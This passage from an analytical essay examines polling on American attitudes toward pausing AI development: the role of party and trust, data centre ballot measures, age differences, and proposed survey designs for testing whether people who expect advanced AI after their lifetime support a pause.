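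We can estimate how much of the link between seeing a risk from AI and wanting a pause could be due to party. In the Politico poll, 70% of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Suppose that 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters wanted a pause, whether or not they saw this risk. If the two groups were the same size, 51.5% of those who saw the risk would want a pause, compared with 50% of those who didn't. Party would therefore produce a gap of only one or two points, so if the real gap were 20 points, some other cause would have to explain nearly all of it.

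Trust is harder to account for because distrust of AI companies could increase support for regulation while reducing fear of extinction. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A person who distrusts them may want strict rules because she thinks they will cut corners, whether or not she expects anyone to die. But distrust could also make her dismiss warnings from people at those companies as marketing, as about a quarter of Americans did in the Politico poll.

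Many people don't trust politicians with AI either. Labow reports that 39% of Americans trusted neither party to handle it well, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. Someone can want regulation but expect any actual law to be useless. Navigator Research found that people most trusted independent experts from outside government and the industry to regulate AI, which may reflect this distrust of politicians.

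One finding does directly link a worry to support for restrictions. CBS News reports that concern about AI taking jobs was especially strong among people who thought the government should restrict AI. CBS News didn't adjust for party or trust, and people who already dislike AI may be more likely to believe it will take jobs.

### What people have actually done

Telling a pollster that you support a slowdown takes seconds, and far fewer people take even a small action such as signing an open letter. The *Statement on Superintelligence* has about 71,000 signatures. If over half of US voters oppose superintelligence, fewer than one in a thousand of them can have signed it, though most have probably never heard of it. Research on climate change found a similar gap. In most countries, more anxious people behaved in greener ways in their daily lives, but they were more likely to protest in only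 some countries.

Americans have voted to limit data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI. In the November 2026 elections, voters approved 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures limiting data centres or related construction, including an outright ban in Ohio, according to TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).

In an August survey of 1,000 Americans, 65% opposed building a data centre in their own community. In their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of electricity and water, while 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and the companies behind it. People who vote against a data centre because of noise or their water supply may slow AI down a little without worrying about AI itself.

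These results are better evidence than the message test that concrete harms lead people to act, because these people voted. But a data centre is much easier to act against than superintelligence. Residents can see the site and vote yes or no on it. No American has had the chance to vote on superintelligence, so we can't tell from these results how many would vote to stop it.

Opposition to data centres may also have affected which candidates people chose. Among opponents, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic candidate for the House of Representatives and 25% for the Republican. Opposition was still linked to vote choice after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. However, many Democratic candidates campaigned against data centres, so some voters may have adopted the view of a candidate they already liked.

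Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, write that more than half of voters in those elections called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice. In a poll by The Argument earlier in the year, only 6% named AI among their two most important issues. Both results can be true, because a voter can have more than two major factors and the later question included data centres. AI may well have become more important to voters over those months, but the two figures can't show by how much.

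### People who expect AI after their lifetime

People who expect to die before advanced AI arrives might see little reason to slow it down. They might also want it sooner, in the hope that it will cure them, or want it delayed for their grandchildren's sake. No poll seems to ask whether people expect to live to see AGI, so we can't directly compare support for action between those who do and those who don't.

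Menon and Zhang's experiment provides some indirect evidence. Someone who was 50 in 2024 would be 86 in 2060, so many of the older respondents would be near the end of their lives or dead by the latest forecast date. If people stop caring about problems they won't live to see, we would expect the 2060 group to be less supportive than the 2026 group, but overall it wasn't. However, retired people have no job to lose on either date, and the experiment's summary doesn't give separate results for older people.

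Age is a tempting substitute, because older people are less likely to live to see advanced AI. The results conflict.

| Poll | Younger adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026: AI is developing too fast | 70% of those under 30 | 60% of those aged 60 and over |
| Axios Harris, 2025: companies should get AI right, even if progress is slower | 74% of Gen Z, 63% of Millennials | 91% of Boomers |

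The AP-NORC figures come from Pointer (2026), *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, and the Axios Harris figures come from The Daily Beast (2025), *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*. If AP-NORC's sample matched the ages of the adult population, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about eight points, so young people were probably somewhat more likely to think AI was moving too fast. In the earlier Axios Harris poll, the oldest group was by far the most cautious.

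Young people may have become more worried between the two polls, as they did about jobs. The questions also differed, since the Axios Harris question was about whether companies should rush and risk mistakes, which older people may dislike in any product. Millennials, then roughly 29 to 44, were less cautious than both younger and older people, which a simple theory about remaining years of life can't explain.

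Majorities of every generation want more regulation, according to Navigator Research. In the message test, people aged 65 and over, particularly those with adult children, responded most strongly to warnings about jobs and children. Most of them will never look for work again, so they were presumably thinking of their families or society. If they care about other people's jobs, they may also care about dangers that will come after they die, though the messages included no dates.

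Age is a poor substitute for whether people expect to live to see AGI. Older people use AI less, follow the news more and vote differently, and any of these could affect their support for a pause. They also don't consistently expect AGI later than young people do. Two 70-year-olds can disagree about whether they will live to see it, but a table of results by age puts them in the same group.

A better survey would ask people when they expect advanced AI, whether they expect to be alive then, how worried they are and which policies they support. Researchers could then compare people of the same age, party and level of trust who differ in whether they expect to live to see advanced AI. They would need a very large sample. In the Swedish survey, only 5% thought AGI was more than 20 years away, so a similar poll of 2,000 people would include about 100 of them, with a margin of error of around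 ten points. Even fewer would expect AGI to arrive after their own death.

An experiment would avoid this problem. Researchers could ask one group of 70-year-olds to suppose that superintelligence will arrive in 2035 and another to suppose 2065, with the same chance of extinction in both cases. They would then ask both groups whether they supported a pause that raised everyone's taxes, so that support would cost them money. Asking people in their twenties the same questions would show whether any difference came from the date itself or from expecting to be dead by then.
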